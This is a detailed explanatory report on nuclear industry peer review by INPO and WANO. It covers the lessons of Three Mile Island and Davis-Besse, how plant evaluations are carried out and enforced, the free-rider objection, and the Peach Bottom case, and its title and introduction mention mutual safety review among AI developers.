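# Peer review of nuclear plants by INPO and WANO, the Davis-Besse corrosion, and mutual review among AI developers

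## From Three Mile Island to INPO and WANO

In the nuclear industry, peer review means that a team including staff from other operators inspects an operator's power plant. American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, and began reviewing one another's plants through it in 1980. They still pay for it. Operators elsewhere took up the practice in the 1990s through the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which was founded after the 1986 accident at Chernobyl. Neither body replaces the government regulator, which in the United States is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The reviewers' findings stay confidential, so outsiders seldom learn how good a review was. One exception is the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where several kinds of reviewers missed severe corrosion until 2002. Some people now propose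 that developers of advanced AI inspect one another's safety work in a similar way, with INPO as a precedent.

### How a pressurized water reactor works

Three Mile Island and Davis-Besse both used the most common type of power reactor, the pressurized water reactor. Its fuel is uranium pellets stacked inside long, thin metal tubes. When uranium atoms split, they release heat and neutrons, which split more atoms. Pumps drive water past the tubes to carry the heat away. A pressure of about 150 atmospheres keeps this water liquid at about 300 degrees Celsius. The hot water then passes through steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water, called feedwater, to make steam for the turbine. If the feedwater stops, the steam generators can no longer remove heat from the reactor's water.

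Operators control the reaction with rods that absorb neutrons and slide into the fuel from above. Dropping all the rods at once, a "scram", stops the chain reaction within seconds. For slower adjustments, operators dissolve boric acid in the cooling water, because boron also absorbs neutrons. If this water leaks and evaporates, it leaves boric acid deposits, a crust that can reveal the leak. The fuel sits in a thick steel vessel with a bolted lid called the reactor vessel head. Each control rod moves in and out through a tube in the lid called a nozzle. The containment, a sealed building of concrete and steel, surrounds all this and is meant to hold in whatever escapes.

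Just after a scram, the fuel still gives off about 6 per cent of its full heat because the fragments of split atoms keep decaying. That is enough to melt the fuel if the cooling water is lost, so emergency pumps can force more water in. In the 1970s operators judged how much water the reactor had by the level in the pressurizer, a tall tank connected to the reactor's piping. A cushion of steam at the top of the tank keeps the pressure steady, and a relief valve opens when the pressure climbs too high.

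### The same fault twice

On 24 September 1977 Davis-Besse lost its feedwater. The reactor's water heated up and expanded, the pressure rose, and the relief valve opened as designed but then failed to close. Coolant poured out through the valve, yet the pressurizer's gauge showed the level rising. The pressure had fallen so far that water elsewhere in the system was boiling, and the steam pushed water up into the pressurizer. The crew had been trained never to let the pressurizer fill completely, so they turned off the emergency pumps. In *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor that day, counts five licensed operators who made that decision or went along with it. After about twenty minutes he understood what was happening, and the plant came through safely.

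Unit 2 at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, was a sister plant from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. On 28 March 1979 it too lost feedwater, its relief valve stuck open, the pressurizer level rose, and the operators cut back the emergency water. This time the valve stayed open for more than two hours, and about half the core melted. In *Three Mile Island*, a history sponsored by the NRC, Walker (2004) judges that the accident was a severe crisis for people living nearby but did not release enough radiation to seriously threaten their health.

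Derivan followed the news from Pennsylvania and could not understand why the other crew had not known. Two internal Babcock & Wilcox memos partly explain why. On 1 November 1977 an employee named Kelly, troubled that the Davis-Besse crew had stopped the emergency pumps without regard to the pressure, wrote to his superiors suggesting new guidelines for operators. He asked for their thoughts but did not press for a decision. The matter went down to a colleague named Walters, who replied on 10 November that the crew had responded correctly given their training. Walters also assumed that pressure and pressurizer level would move in the same direction during a leak, though they had not at Davis-Besse. The NRC had the plant's own report of the event, but according to Derivan, the NRC's regional office disliked the report because it did not blame the operators. The manufacturer and the regulator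 both had the facts, but the crew at Three Mile Island still had the old instruction.

Derivan blames the accident on that instruction, whereas the official inquiry listed operator error as a fundamental cause and the missed warning only as a contributing one. He is defending his own decision, and his suspicion that the investigators knew better and kept quiet is, in his own word, speculation. But the Walters memo supports what he says about the training. Licensing standards were also low. According to *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry*, a reactor operator needed a high-school education, two years of power plant experience, only one of them nuclear, and a mark of 70 per cent in the examination. Training covered routine work and minor malfunctions but very little about serious accidents.

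Whichever view of the blame is right, a crew in Ohio had encountered the fault eighteen months earlier, and nobody had passed on what the crew learned. The industry calls such knowledge operating experience, meaning reports of faults and events that are shared so that other plants can act before the same thing happens to them.

### What the Kemeny Commission asked of the industry

President Carter appointed a commission of inquiry under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. The commission reported in October 1979. At a joint hearing on October 31, printed as U.S. Congress' *Report of the President's Commission on Three Mile Island Accident* (1980), Senator Alan Simpson agreed with the commissioners that the NRC and the industry had both handled operating experience badly. Senator Gary Hart, who chaired the hearing, called their work a "striking indictment" of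 both.

The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* called for strict government standards and for a single administrator to run the regulator in place of its five-member commission. The Kemeny commissioners did not expect rules to be enough, because a plant can meet every requirement and still be unsafe. Their first recommendation to the industry was therefore that it must change its attitude and "set and police its own standards of excellence".

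### How the utilities founded INPO

On its web page *our history*, INPO presents its formal establishment in December 1979 as a response to the commission, but the plan was older. Notes by the NRC (1979) from that summer already describe an institute of about 200 people, due to start work by January 1980, though its promoters still had to convince some 250 chief executives. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) makes the more modest claim that the commission helped to influence the industry's decision.

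The founders gave their own account at a public meeting in Washington on 11 March 1980, transcribed in the NRC's *Progress, Status & Plans of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1980). William Lee of Duke Power, who chaired INPO's board, said that by April and May of 1979 many in the industry had realized they had mistakenly "equated safety with compliance with regulation". He said utilities across the country now understood how much they depended on one another for safety and for the future of nuclear energy. This situation, in which an accident at any one firm would hurt them all, is called shared fate. It brought together companies owned by investors, the public and cooperatives, which Lee said he had never seen happen before.

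INPO considered 107 candidates for its first president and chose Eugene "Dennis" Wilkinson, a retired vice admiral and the first captain of USS Nautilus, the first nuclear-powered submarine. The nuclear navy already sent examiners aboard its ships to watch crews run their reactors and to grade them. Wilkinson's plan for INPO looks similar. People with operating experience would inspect plants on a regular schedule, watching them operate as well as reading their procedures. They would compare what they saw with "benchmarks of excellence", a phrase the founders preferred to "standards". All the technical staff, including Wilkinson, would take part in the hands-on work. He told the commissioners his long service had taught him that if you set the standard at 90 per cent, you will not get 90. The naval connection has lasted. World Nuclear News' *INPO chooses new leader* announced the appointment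 of Robert Willard, a former commander of two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, and he was still running the institute in January 2026.

Wilkinson answered to a board drawn from the companies he was about to inspect. This was a departure from the navy, where examiners answer to commanders who can remove a ship's captain.

INPO's board still consists of its own chief executive and chief executives of member companies, according to INPO's chapter in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026. The board elects INPO's president and approves the annual dues, which depend on how many sites and reactors a member has. INPO started with a budget of $11 million for 1980 and now spends about $110 million a year. An advisory council of 10 to 15 people from outside the industry comments on the work, but only the board makes decisions. In principle, then,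 the executives whose plants are inspected could cut INPO's budget or press it to be more lenient. INPO replies that the same executives have an interest in catching the weakest plant among them. In *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), an INPO executive vice president says that board members expect INPO to be demanding of their own companies.

Members supply staff as well as money. Employees on loan from utilities, usually for 18 to 24 months, make up about a third of INPO's technical staff, and INPO expected about 650 more to join for short assignments, such as plant visits, in 2025. Wilkinson had wanted this from the start because he thought borrowed staff would bring current knowledge of the plants and go home having seen good and bad practice at many others.

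Every company licensed to build or operate a commercial nuclear plant in the United States, currently 22 in all, has always belonged to INPO, though no law requires it. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) found several new reactor companies reluctant to take part. Of nine firms in a government pilot programme for advanced reactors, only one had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. One of the others thought it was too early to commit because the NRC had not yet decided how to oversee very small reactors.

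### Chernobyl and WANO

In April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded and spread radioactive material across much of Europe. WANO's *Safety is everyone's business* says the accident ended any illusion that an operator could work solely within its own company or country. Operators from East and West founded WANO in Moscow on 15 May 1989, with Britain's Lord Marshall of Goring as its first chairman. An international team carried out its first peer review in 1992, at the Paks plant in Hungary. WANO now has more than 125 members, which run more than 460 reactors.

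WANO works through regional centres in Atlanta, Paris, Moscow and Tokyo. Each centre answers to its own regional governing board for the quality of its work, and to the WANO office in London for carrying out common policies. Membership only partly follows geography. The Atlanta centre serves the United States, Canada and Mexico, but also Romania, South Africa, the United Arab Emirates and some plants in China. Because of the war between Russia and Ukraine, several utilities have moved from the Moscow centre to the Paris one. The Chernobyl site made the same change, as Chornobyl NPP's *ChNPP changes its affiliation to the WANO Paris Centre* records. WANO is also developing a centre in China, where the office described in its *Shanghai Office* has reached the second of three planned stages.

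INPO is separate from WANO, but it runs WANO's Atlanta centre and represents the American utilities within WANO. Many WANO programmes follow INPO models, according to World Nuclear News' *Two decades of WANO*, and the two now publish joint objectives that their teams use to assess plants. An American plant's regular INPO evaluation takes the form of a WANO peer review, so the plant does not receive two independent inspections.

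### Who is responsible for what

| Body | Who controls it | Its part in safety | What it measures against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Its owners | Runs the plant and bears sole responsibility for its safety | Its licence and its own goals |
| NRC | US government | Licenses and inspects plants, enforces the rules, can order a shutdown | Legal minimum |
| INPO | US operators | Evaluates and assists plants, spreads operating experience | Industry standards, often above the legal minimum |
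| WANO | Operators worldwide | Does similar work across borders | Objectives it publishes jointly with INPO |

In practice the NRC relies partly on INPO. It uses operating data that INPO collects. It also relies on an accrediting board within INPO's training academy to judge whether utilities train their staff properly, and checks that process once a year. When INPO finds a breach of federal rules, it first leaves the utility to report it, but must make sure the NRC is told if the utility does not do so. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does", and has cited the industry's strong safety culture to support a plan for fewer government inspections. Relying more on INPO in this way makes the NRC's own inspections less of a separate check.

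INPO and WANO carry out mutual review, in which competitors, or a body that the competitors own, do the inspecting. INPO calls its peer reviews "evaluations." A third-party audit is done by an outside body that the inspected firms do not own, as when an accounting firm examines a company's books. INPO calls itself independent, and its staff do work apart from the plants they evaluate, but it is not a third party.

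Safety culture, the quality Nieh was praising, means the habits and priorities that determine whether an organisation puts safety before output. The American industry's official definition covers only a good safety culture, one whose values and behaviours "serve to make nuclear safety the overriding priority". But a plant can also have a poor safety culture without breaking any rule. INPO expects every evaluation team to look for early signs of decline and to discuss what it has seen with the utility's chief executive before the visit ends.

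## Carrying out a plant evaluation

A nuclear plant undergoes a full WANO peer review every four years. A team of about 18 to 25 people spends at least ten working days at the plant, watches the staff work, questions them, and reports in confidence on where the plant falls short of the industry's standard. In the United States, INPO runs these reviews and makes a smaller visit of its own halfway between them, so a team visits each American plant about every two years.

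### The four-year cycle

INPO introduced its halfway visit, the Continuum Site Visit, in 2021. The team's size depends on how well the plant is doing. In its chapter of the NRC's national report, INPO describes a basic team of four: the employee who monitors the plant between visits, a specialist in how organisations work, a representative for the closing meeting, and one person from another operator. The team makes a new assessment of the plant. WANO's other centres instead use the halfway point to follow up on problems the last full team found. WANO moved to this schedule after the 2011 Fukushima accident, according to WANO's *Peer Review*.

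| | INPO, in the United States | WANO's Moscow, Paris and Tokyo centres |
|---|---|---|
| Full peer review | Every four years | Every four years |
| Halfway visit | New assessment by four or more people | Follow-up on earlier findings by a small team |
| Monitoring between visits | Summary sent to the plant twice a quarter | New data every quarter |
| Training | One area of the review, plus separate accreditation every six years | One area of the review |

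Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes an earlier arrangement in which a team spent two weeks at each American plant every two years. INPO changed its approach to reduce the burden on strong plants and concentrate on those most likely to decline. That makes sense if INPO can tell which plants are likely to decline. A plant that looks better than it is will now get a small team, led by the person who has been judging it from a distance.

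The monitoring therefore matters more than it used to. Each INPO monitor follows about six plants. WANO collects around 60 indicators, such as whether maintenance backlogs are growing, and by the end of 2025 it was doing so for more than 400 reactors (Dalton, 2026, *WANO Increases Ability To Monitor Nuclear Plant Performance And Predict Trends*). Software that draws on 35 years of peer reviews helps WANO predict which plants will get worse. This can reveal a decline long before the next review team is due. But much of the data comes from the plants, so it will not include faults that nobody there has noticed.

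INPO also reviews each company's headquarters every six years, because headquarters often makes the decisions about money, staffing and priorities. A team that looked only at the plant might blame the plant's managers for a shortage they had no power to fix.

### The written standard

Reviewers measure a plant against INPO and WANO's joint *Performance Objectives and Criteria*. Each objective states a result that a plant should achieve in one area of its work, and the criteria below it describe what that involves. Alexey Kovynev, a former shift supervisor at Ukraine's Zaporozhie plant who joined his first review team in 2013, thought the document read like a description of an ideal nuclear station (*Inside a WANO peer review*, Nuclear Engineering International, 2014).

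A full review covers nine areas that correspond roughly to departments or specialisms: operations, maintenance, engineering, radiological protection, chemistry, training, emergency preparedness, fire protection and industrial safety. Another seven, including equipment reliability, work planning and the use of operating experience, cut across departments. The team also considers safety culture, leadership and staff professionalism.

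Utilities help to write the standard, but INPO does not adjust it to suit any one company's circumstances. If a plant's agreement with a trade union conflicts with the standard, the plant has to resolve the conflict. Excellence is harder to define than compliance, which is a drawback of setting the standard above the legal minimum. *Reflections on the WANO Peer Review Process* (Wahlström, Wilpert and Rollenhagen, 2003), which drew on WANO's documents and discussions with its staff, concluded that reviewers rely heavily on unwritten ideas of good performance from their own plants. These ideas help reviewers notice things that are not on any checklist, but also make it difficult to say what should count as a problem.

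The standard mainly covers how people run a plant. WANO checks whether operators properly manage the design features that keep a reactor safe but, according to Nuclear Plant Journal (2018), it does not evaluate the design or recommend changes to it. A plant could therefore do well in a review and still have a weakness in its design.

### Choosing the team

According to Kovynev (2014), a WANO team leader must have reached about the level of plant manager and have at least ten years' experience in the industry, while the other reviewers need at least five years and a post such as department head or shift manager. Where possible, the team includes someone from each of WANO's regional centres. Everyone receives training in observation and interviewing, along with a guide that breaks each area into questions.

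Most members of a WANO team come from other operators. Wahlström and colleagues point out that team members are paid only their direct costs, so the system depends on goodwill from them and their employers. INPO's teams mix permanent, loaned and visiting staff, but in the basic four-person team for a Continuum Site Visit, only one member is certain to be visiting from another plant.

The case for using peers is that they know the work. A visiting maintenance manager may recognise a shortcut that people at their own plant have tried, and can talk with the staff about why it is tempting. But peers may accept a bad habit as normal if it is common at their own plants. Wahlström and colleagues suggested occasionally adding safety managers from other fields, such as airlines, chemicals or health care, to the team.

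Teams vary in size. The team at Russia's Kursk plant had 27 reviewers from ten countries, according to *WANO Peer Review Started at Kursk NPP*, by the state nuclear company Rosatom. At Novovoronezh, also in Russia, 12 reviewers covered 12 areas in two weeks in August 2021, Nuclear Engineering International reported. Reviewers usually work in pairs, one pair to an area. With 12 people for 12 areas, a second person with the same expertise is less likely to catch what the first missed.

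### What the plant sends in advance

About six months before a WANO review, the plant sends the team information including the site layout, organisation charts, procedures, performance figures, equipment testing schedules, analyses of past events, and the plant's self-assessment. The team leader and a few colleagues also make a short preliminary visit. INPO likes to send observers during an outage, when the reactor is shut down for refuelling and repairs, or at another busy time, because the main visit may fall in a quiet period.

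With this preparation, reviewers can arrive knowing which pumps have been failing and which department is short-staffed. They will also have read the plant's own explanation of its troubles, so they may focus on problems the managers already know about. The plant has also had months to prepare. Wahlström and colleagues foresaw that reviews might one day yield very few observations, either because plants had improved or because they had learned what reviewers usually ask.

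### The weeks on site

In 2003 a WANO review took about three weeks. The team spent the first week on training and getting to know the plant, the second mainly on observation and discussion, and the third mainly on clearing up questions and writing.

On arrival the reviewers tour the plant in groups. The plant assigns each area a counterpart, an employee who helps the reviewers and, in Kovynev's experience, usually answers most of their questions. Partners often split up so they can review more. A counterpart saves the reviewers a great deal of time in an unfamiliar plant with thousands of documents, but much of what they learn then comes from someone the plant chose.

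*Independent Oversight* (Selting, 2018), a WANO guideline for the units operators use to check their own plants, advises reviewers to observe a job from the briefing beforehand until the end. People behave differently when a stranger is watching, so the observer should stay long enough for them to get used to it. Selting also warns that observers who expect good work tend to see it, and that a task nobody is doing is harder to notice than one somebody is doing badly.

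Interviews let reviewers ask what happened last month, whether staff understand their duties, and why they do a job a certain way. WANO tells its reviewers to act as partners, not inspectors, and promises confidentiality so that staff will speak freely. Even so, Kovynev admits that nobody who likes their job enjoys having it reviewed. International teams often need interpreters, which makes conversation slower and perhaps less frank.

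Reviewers also watch the control-room crew respond to emergencies in a simulator, a training copy of the control room. Otherwise, they could visit for years without seeing how the crew would handle a serious leak. The test is limited because the crew know they are in a simulator and that someone is assessing them.

The team can hardly observe the inside of the equipment. Reviewers cannot look into a sealed pipe or a running reactor, and radiation keeps people away from much of the machinery near the fuel. The reviewers can read the plant's inspection records and ask how it carried out the inspections. If the plant's inspectors did not look, or misunderstood what they saw, the records will mislead the reviewers too.

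INPO partly makes up for this with separate visits by technical specialists, who typically prepare for a week and then spend a week at the plant. It began steam generator visits in 1996, after years of trouble with leaking and burst tubes. In 2003 it added visits on leaks from the reactor's cooling system, because leaking boric acid had corroded parts at several plants. These specialists know much more about damaged metal than a general team does, but they too mostly review how well the plant looks for damage and manages it.

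### From an observation to an area for improvement

An area for improvement is a gap between the plant's performance and excellence that harms or could harm safety or reliability. One untidy room or one missed signature is seldom enough to establish one. The team needs facts that show how widespread the problem is, its actual or possible consequences, and its probable cause.

Reviewers bring their observations to a daily team meeting. The others ask "so what?" about each one, and the reviewer has to explain why it matters. The team also meets the plant's representatives every day so that the plant can correct mistakes. These meetings give the plant less reason to reject the report later, but they also give it many chances to explain away awkward facts, and the team has to judge which explanations are good.

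The reviewers then look for patterns. In Selting's method, they write each fact on a sticky note, with their initials and the source. They put the notes under headings on a wall chart and move them around until related facts are together. They can put a copy of a note under a second heading. For an important problem, the team then fills in a worksheet, typically with four to six examples, and considers possible causes such as poor procedures, weak supervision, lack of time or inadequate training. The team writes down what the problem is only after these steps, because if it named the problem first, it might look for facts to fit.

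INPO and WANO do not publish their findings. The NRC released a copy of INPO (1981), an evaluation of the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee, but the spaces under "Finding", "Recommendation" and "Response" are blank. For some other evaluations of that period, the NRC (2020) released only the factual portions. The following example is therefore invented.

Suppose a reviewer watches two technicians test a pressure gauge, one of several that can trigger a scram. They close a small valve to isolate the gauge, test it, and open the valve again. The procedure requires the second technician to go to the valve and check it independently, but he signs the form from across the room.

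A good note would be "The second technician signed for the valve check without going to the valve." Calling the technicians careless would be an opinion, which the plant could dispute. At the team meeting, someone asks "so what?" The reviewer answers that if the valve had stayed closed, the gauge would have stopped responding to the reactor's pressure. The other gauges would still have worked, but the same habit could disable more than one of them.

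Over the next few days, other reviewers add related facts:

- On 5 of 30 completed forms, the same person signed at the same minute for valves on different floors.
- A maintenance supervisor says in an interview that he has not watched one of these checks all year.
- Twice in the past year the plant found a valve in the wrong position after maintenance. Both times it retrained the technician and closed the case.
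- Operators, who have to make similar checks, did so correctly all four times that reviewers watched them.

The team first filed these notes under maintenance, leadership, learning from events, and operations. Together they point to a problem in the maintenance department that does not seem to extend to the operators. The team might write: "Maintenance technicians sometimes sign for independent checks they have not made. This may have contributed to two valves being in the wrong position. Supervisors seldom watch the checks, and managers have treated each error as one person's lapse."

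The finding is much more useful than the first note. If the team had reported only the signature, the plant could have reprimanded one technician and changed nothing else. The plant still has to find out why supervisors stay away. They may have too much paperwork, or they may trust experienced technicians.

Selting advises against building a problem out of one or two notes. This protects a plant from sweeping conclusions based on a bad morning, but it may also lead reviewers to drop an isolated observation that is the only visible sign of a serious fault. They would presumably report an obvious danger straight away, so the difficulty lies with facts that nobody yet recognises as dangerous.

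Team members can also disagree. Wahlström and colleagues heard anecdotes of reviewers who objected strongly to a practice mainly because people in their own country did things differently. Others on the team can challenge such a view, which is one advantage of a mixed group. The leader has to settle the argument and tone down blunt wording without losing a criticism that was right.

### The exit meeting and the report

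Before leaving, the team goes over its conclusions with the plant's managers to make sure the managers understand them and accept the facts. The main findings then go to the company's chief executive at an exit meeting. This prevents plant managers from softening the news before it reaches the chief executive, who can provide money or staff that they cannot. At INPO's halfway visits, where a finding is called an "area of concern", the team often adds comments that it cannot fully support with evidence. This lets experienced reviewers raise their worries even if those would be dropped when the team sorts its facts.

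Teams also record strengths that other plants could copy, and INPO gives the plant an overall score. At WANO, regional centre staff who were not on the team check the findings for consistency. A WANO team at Rovno in Ukraine identified only seven areas for improvement, according to World Nuclear News' *Ukraine applauds WANO's pilot cross-centre review at Rovno*.

INPO has tried giving teams more time to think before they finish an evaluation. Utilities Service Alliance's *New INPO evaluation process pilots at Prairie Island* (2019) describes a pilot at the Prairie Island plant in Minnesota, where the full team spent a week on site and the next week in Atlanta, reading and drafting. A smaller team then returned to the plant to check the findings. Drafting away from the plant gives reviewers some distance from their hosts, but most of them can then no longer easily check a doubtful fact in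 person.

### The plant's response and the follow-up

The plant replies in writing with what it intends to do about each problem. INPO's members must address all their areas for improvement, but they choose the remedies. Both INPO and WANO can send people to help from plants that do the job well. Because the plant chooses the remedy, reviewers don't have to judge their own solutions at the next visit. However, the plant can choose a remedy that deals with the examples in the report without addressing their cause.

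WANO's follow-up team is smaller than the original review team, often includes some of its members, and stays for less time. At the Kola plant in Russia, the follow-up team spent five days checking progress on findings from 2017, according to World Nuclear News' *Russia's Kola plant completes second WANO review*. Returning reviewers can compare what they see with what they remember. But follow-up teams look mostly at old problems, and new ones may have appeared since.

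Reviewers often report the same findings again in later reviews. Wahlström and colleagues offer three possible reasons. A finding may be too abstract to connect with anyone's daily work. It may reflect a dilemma in the organisation that has no satisfactory solution. Or the plant may have too many urgent tasks. WANO's staff agreed that this was a problem but had no clear view of how to solve it. In the invented example, the plant could send every technician on a course about valve checks and still get the same finding four years later, because the supervisors were as busy as before.

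### Sharing operating experience

A review deals with one plant at a time. To spread lessons like the one from Davis-Besse in 1977, American plants now enter reports of events in a database that INPO runs. They have six INPO business days, 30 days or 90 days to submit a report, depending on its priority. INPO's analysts look for events that matter to other plants and for trends that staff at a single plant could not see.

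WANO issues a Significant Operating Experience Report for the most important lessons, with recommendations for every plant. Reviewers receive a briefing on these recommendations before a visit and check what the plant has done about them. INPO used the same name for its own reports for many years. *Origins of H&OP in the Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (Muschara, 2021) lists one from 1992 on preventing events caused by human performance and another from 2010 on "engaged, thinking" organisations. INPO now issues event reports at four levels. Members must follow the recommendations in Level 1 and 2 reports, and INPO teams check on site whether the plant's measures have worked. Level 3 and 4 reports provide information without recommendations.

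INPO can turn a lesson into a requirement, as it did with damaged fuel. In 2017 and 2018 it sent teams of one fuel specialist and two people from other operators to plants where fuel rods had failed. It told the industry about the main causes in mid-2018. In 2019 it issued a Level 2 report with a new standard for preventing failures caused by debris, the loose material that cooling water can carry into the fuel. Even plants that had never had the problem then had to guard against it, and INPO's teams could check that they did.

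Someone still has to recognise that an event is worth reporting, and people at other plants have to see that it could happen to them. Both are hardest when the event ended well. A plant can also complete every recommended action on paper without learning from it, so reviewers need to look at the work itself as well as the list of completed actions. Politics can also limit the sharing of reports. INPO's policy is to give WANO all its event reports, but American export controls have restricted this in recent years.

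### Accrediting the training

INPO also evaluates how American plants train the people who run and maintain them. It sends a team to examine the training programmes, and the National Nuclear Accrediting Board decides whether to accredit them. The plant must renew each accreditation every six years. If the board finds serious problems, it can delay a first accreditation, put a programme on probation, or withdraw its accreditation.

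A board decides on accreditation, so the final decision does not rest with the people who inspected the training and may have advised the plant about it. The board includes former NRC executives, and NRC staff may watch its sessions and, on request, join the teams that evaluate training at the plants. Peer review then partly checks the results, because if a crew with accredited training does badly in the simulator, something is wrong with the training, the crew or the accreditation.

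A programme can decline a good deal in six years, though INPO can act sooner if it notices a problem. Accreditation can expose a plant that teaches its operators too little, but a mistake that many plants share, like the old instruction about the pressurizer, is harder to catch. If every plant teaches the same wrong lesson, assessors from the same industry may well approve it, unless an event has already revealed the error and the people who write the courses have heard about it.

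## Making operators act on findings that stay confidential

INPO cannot fine an operator or close its plant. Because it keeps its findings confidential, it also cannot count on newspapers, customers or voters to embarrass a company that ignores them. Instead it tells the company's chief executive how the plant is doing, then the heads of other nuclear companies and, if necessary, the company's own directors. The industry's insurer and the NRC can also put pressure on the company.

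### INPO's substitutes for legal power

An evaluation ends with an overall rating. In the 1980s the scale ran from 1 to 5, and INPO called the lowest category, 5, "marginal". INPO's president discussed the result with the chief executive in private. In a January 1986 letter released by the NRC, Zack Pate, then INPO's president, asked the head of Philadelphia Electric for such a talk after the exit meeting. Every plant receives some areas for improvement, so a chief executive who has never run a reactor may not know whether a long list is normal or alarming, but can easily understand a rating of 5.

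The IBEW, an electrical workers' union, has reported that Arkansas Nuclear One's INPO rating improved from 3 to 1 in two years, on what the union described as a four-point scale. INPO does not publish its ratings, but people at a plant evidently learn and care about them. Managers who care about the rating may also try to impress the reviewers.

INPO returns sooner to plants it rates poorly. In the 1980s it scheduled their next evaluation earlier and sent small teams in between to check on progress.

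INPO also holds a yearly conference for the industry's senior executives, and Reliabilityweb describes a closed session there in which chief executives see the plants ranked from best to worst. Executives whose plants rank lowest sit among people they know well, some of whom have lent staff to the teams that found the faults. But a ranking always puts some plant last, even if every plant is good, and the order might not change if all the plants declined together, so INPO still needs its written standard to detect a shared decline.

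If a chief executive does not respond, INPO's president can write to the company's board or meet its directors, who can replace the chief executive. This is a serious step for INPO, because it depends on chief executives for its budget. It works only if the directors believe INPO over their own management.

Insurance gives operators a financial reason to act on INPO's findings. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by the companies it insures, covers damage to a plant and part of the cost of buying electricity elsewhere while the plant is out of action. It takes INPO's ratings into account when setting premiums, so a poorly rated plant costs more to insure. NEIL also sees the findings behind the ratings. Philadelphia Electric, for example, had to tell INPO to send its evaluation reports to NEIL as a condition of insurance. Congress's auditors, the General Accounting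 Office, found in *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) that the insurers covering nuclear companies' liability to other people did not receive the reports.

Unlike INPO, the NRC can shut a plant. A chief executive knows that an NRC inspector may find the same faults INPO found, and so has a reason to fix them without INPO threatening to call in the regulator.

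### Why competitors would correct one another

Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), gives the best-known explanation of why this might work. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An accident at one plant harms every operator, because the public, politicians and investors will not treat it as one company's problem.
2. Each operator therefore has a reason to care how the others run their plants, and most of all how the worst one does.
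3. No operator can inspect or correct a competitor by itself, so the operators need a common body that can look inside every plant.
4. Through that body they develop shared standards, which people in the industry come to see as a professional duty. Rees calls this "industrial morality".
5. Executives want the respect of their peers. Once their peers know who is falling short, they come under pressure to improve.

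Rees concludes that an industry can hold its members to standards higher than the law requires. He treats the NRC's power as part of the reason operators take INPO seriously, and he does not claim that an industry can do this without a regulator.

The first premise is easy to accept after Three Mile Island, and operators do sometimes act on the second. In 2006, Entergy's River Bend plant was having trouble controlling the reaction in its fuel, and one of its reactor operators contacted Ed McVey, an engineering manager at a competitor, Exelon. According to Reliabilityweb, McVey spent a week at River Bend with the full support of his superiors, and the plant successfully adopted his suggestions.

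But River Bend had asked for help, and a company that thinks it is doing well is harder to correct. Shared fate also gives operators a reason to keep a bad plant out of the news, since a scandal could hurt all of them even if nobody is injured. The first premise therefore supports secrecy as well as correction, and the outcome depends on what operators do with what they know about the plant.

### The free-rider objection

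Critics of such schemes point out that a company can benefit from the industry's good reputation while spending too little on its own plant. As a hypothetical example, suppose a repair costs $20 million and lowers the chance of an accident by one percentage point. The accident would cost the plant's owner $1 billion and each of 50 other operators $100 million.

The owner's expected saving is a hundredth of $1 billion, or $10 million, which is less than the repair costs. Each of the others saves $1 million on average, or $50 million between them. The repair saves the industry $60 million and costs $20 million, but the owner loses $10 million by making it. Shared fate alone therefore doesn't give the owner enough reason to pay for the repair.

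The same problem affects criticism, because any one of the 50 might prefer that somebody else confront the owner. INPO largely deals with this by paying people to inspect and criticise, and splitting the cost among all members.

Defenders of the system reply that ranking and insurance penalize companies for neglect. In the example, avoiding both penalties would have to be worth more than $10 million to the owner. If a bad rating added $1 million a year to the premium, the increase would take about ten years to reach that amount. The ranking might work sooner if the chief executive cares what the other people in the room think. It would have little effect on a chief executive who is close to retirement or thinks INPO is mistaken.

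So the reply is reasonable for companies already inclined to listen. The harder case is a company that does not change after a bad rating, even though its insurer reads the reports.

### Peach Bottom

Philadelphia Electric was such a company. It ran the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, which had two operating reactors and several co-owners. Most of what outsiders know about INPO's dealings with the company comes from a letter Pate wrote to one of the company's directors in January 1988, with a chronology and copies of earlier letters attached.

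INPO evaluated Peach Bottom for the fourth time in December 1984 and found that performance was declining and many of the faults were old. At the exit meeting, INPO gave the chief executive, Lee Everett, and the chief operating officer, John Austin, a note with opinions it normally left out of its reports. INPO wrote that supervisors were unwilling to confront people about poor work, and that the plant's managers thought headquarters might overrule them if they enforced higher standards.

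INPO came back in December 1985, earlier than usual. Pate wrote to Everett that standards at the plant were "unacceptably low", and INPO rated the plant 5. According to the *Peach Bottom chronology* compiled by TMIA, a local campaign group, the evaluation listed 431 shortfalls, 141 of them in how people did their work. Everett's managers were so defensive at the exit meeting in January 1986 that INPO wrote to him again about it.

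On 18 March 1986, operators made a mistake while moving the control rods. Similar mistakes had happened at other plants, but Philadelphia Electric had not trained its operators on them. In April, Pate met privately with Everett and Austin in Philadelphia. A small INPO team visited that month to check progress, and Pate wrote to Everett again in May.

By then the NRC was worried too. In June it sent the company an assessment that described complacency at the plant and defensiveness among its managers. That month it also fined the company $200,000 for a series of operator errors. In November the NRC's chairman and its most senior official met Everett privately.

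Philadelphia Electric started one improvement programme in 1985 and a larger one in 1986, and put the manager of its better plant, Limerick, in charge of both. INPO found some improvement in October 1986 and raised the rating from 5 to 4. Late that year the company also hired six engineers from General Electric, one for each shift, to make the control-room crews more professional.

The operators resented the newcomers. The engineers told Philadelphia Electric's managers what they were seeing on the shifts, and when that had no effect they told the NRC. The NRC's regional office learned on 24 March 1987 that operators had been sleeping in the control room, according to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987). On 31 March the NRC ordered the company to shut down Unit 3 within 36 hours. Unit 2 was already off for refuelling.

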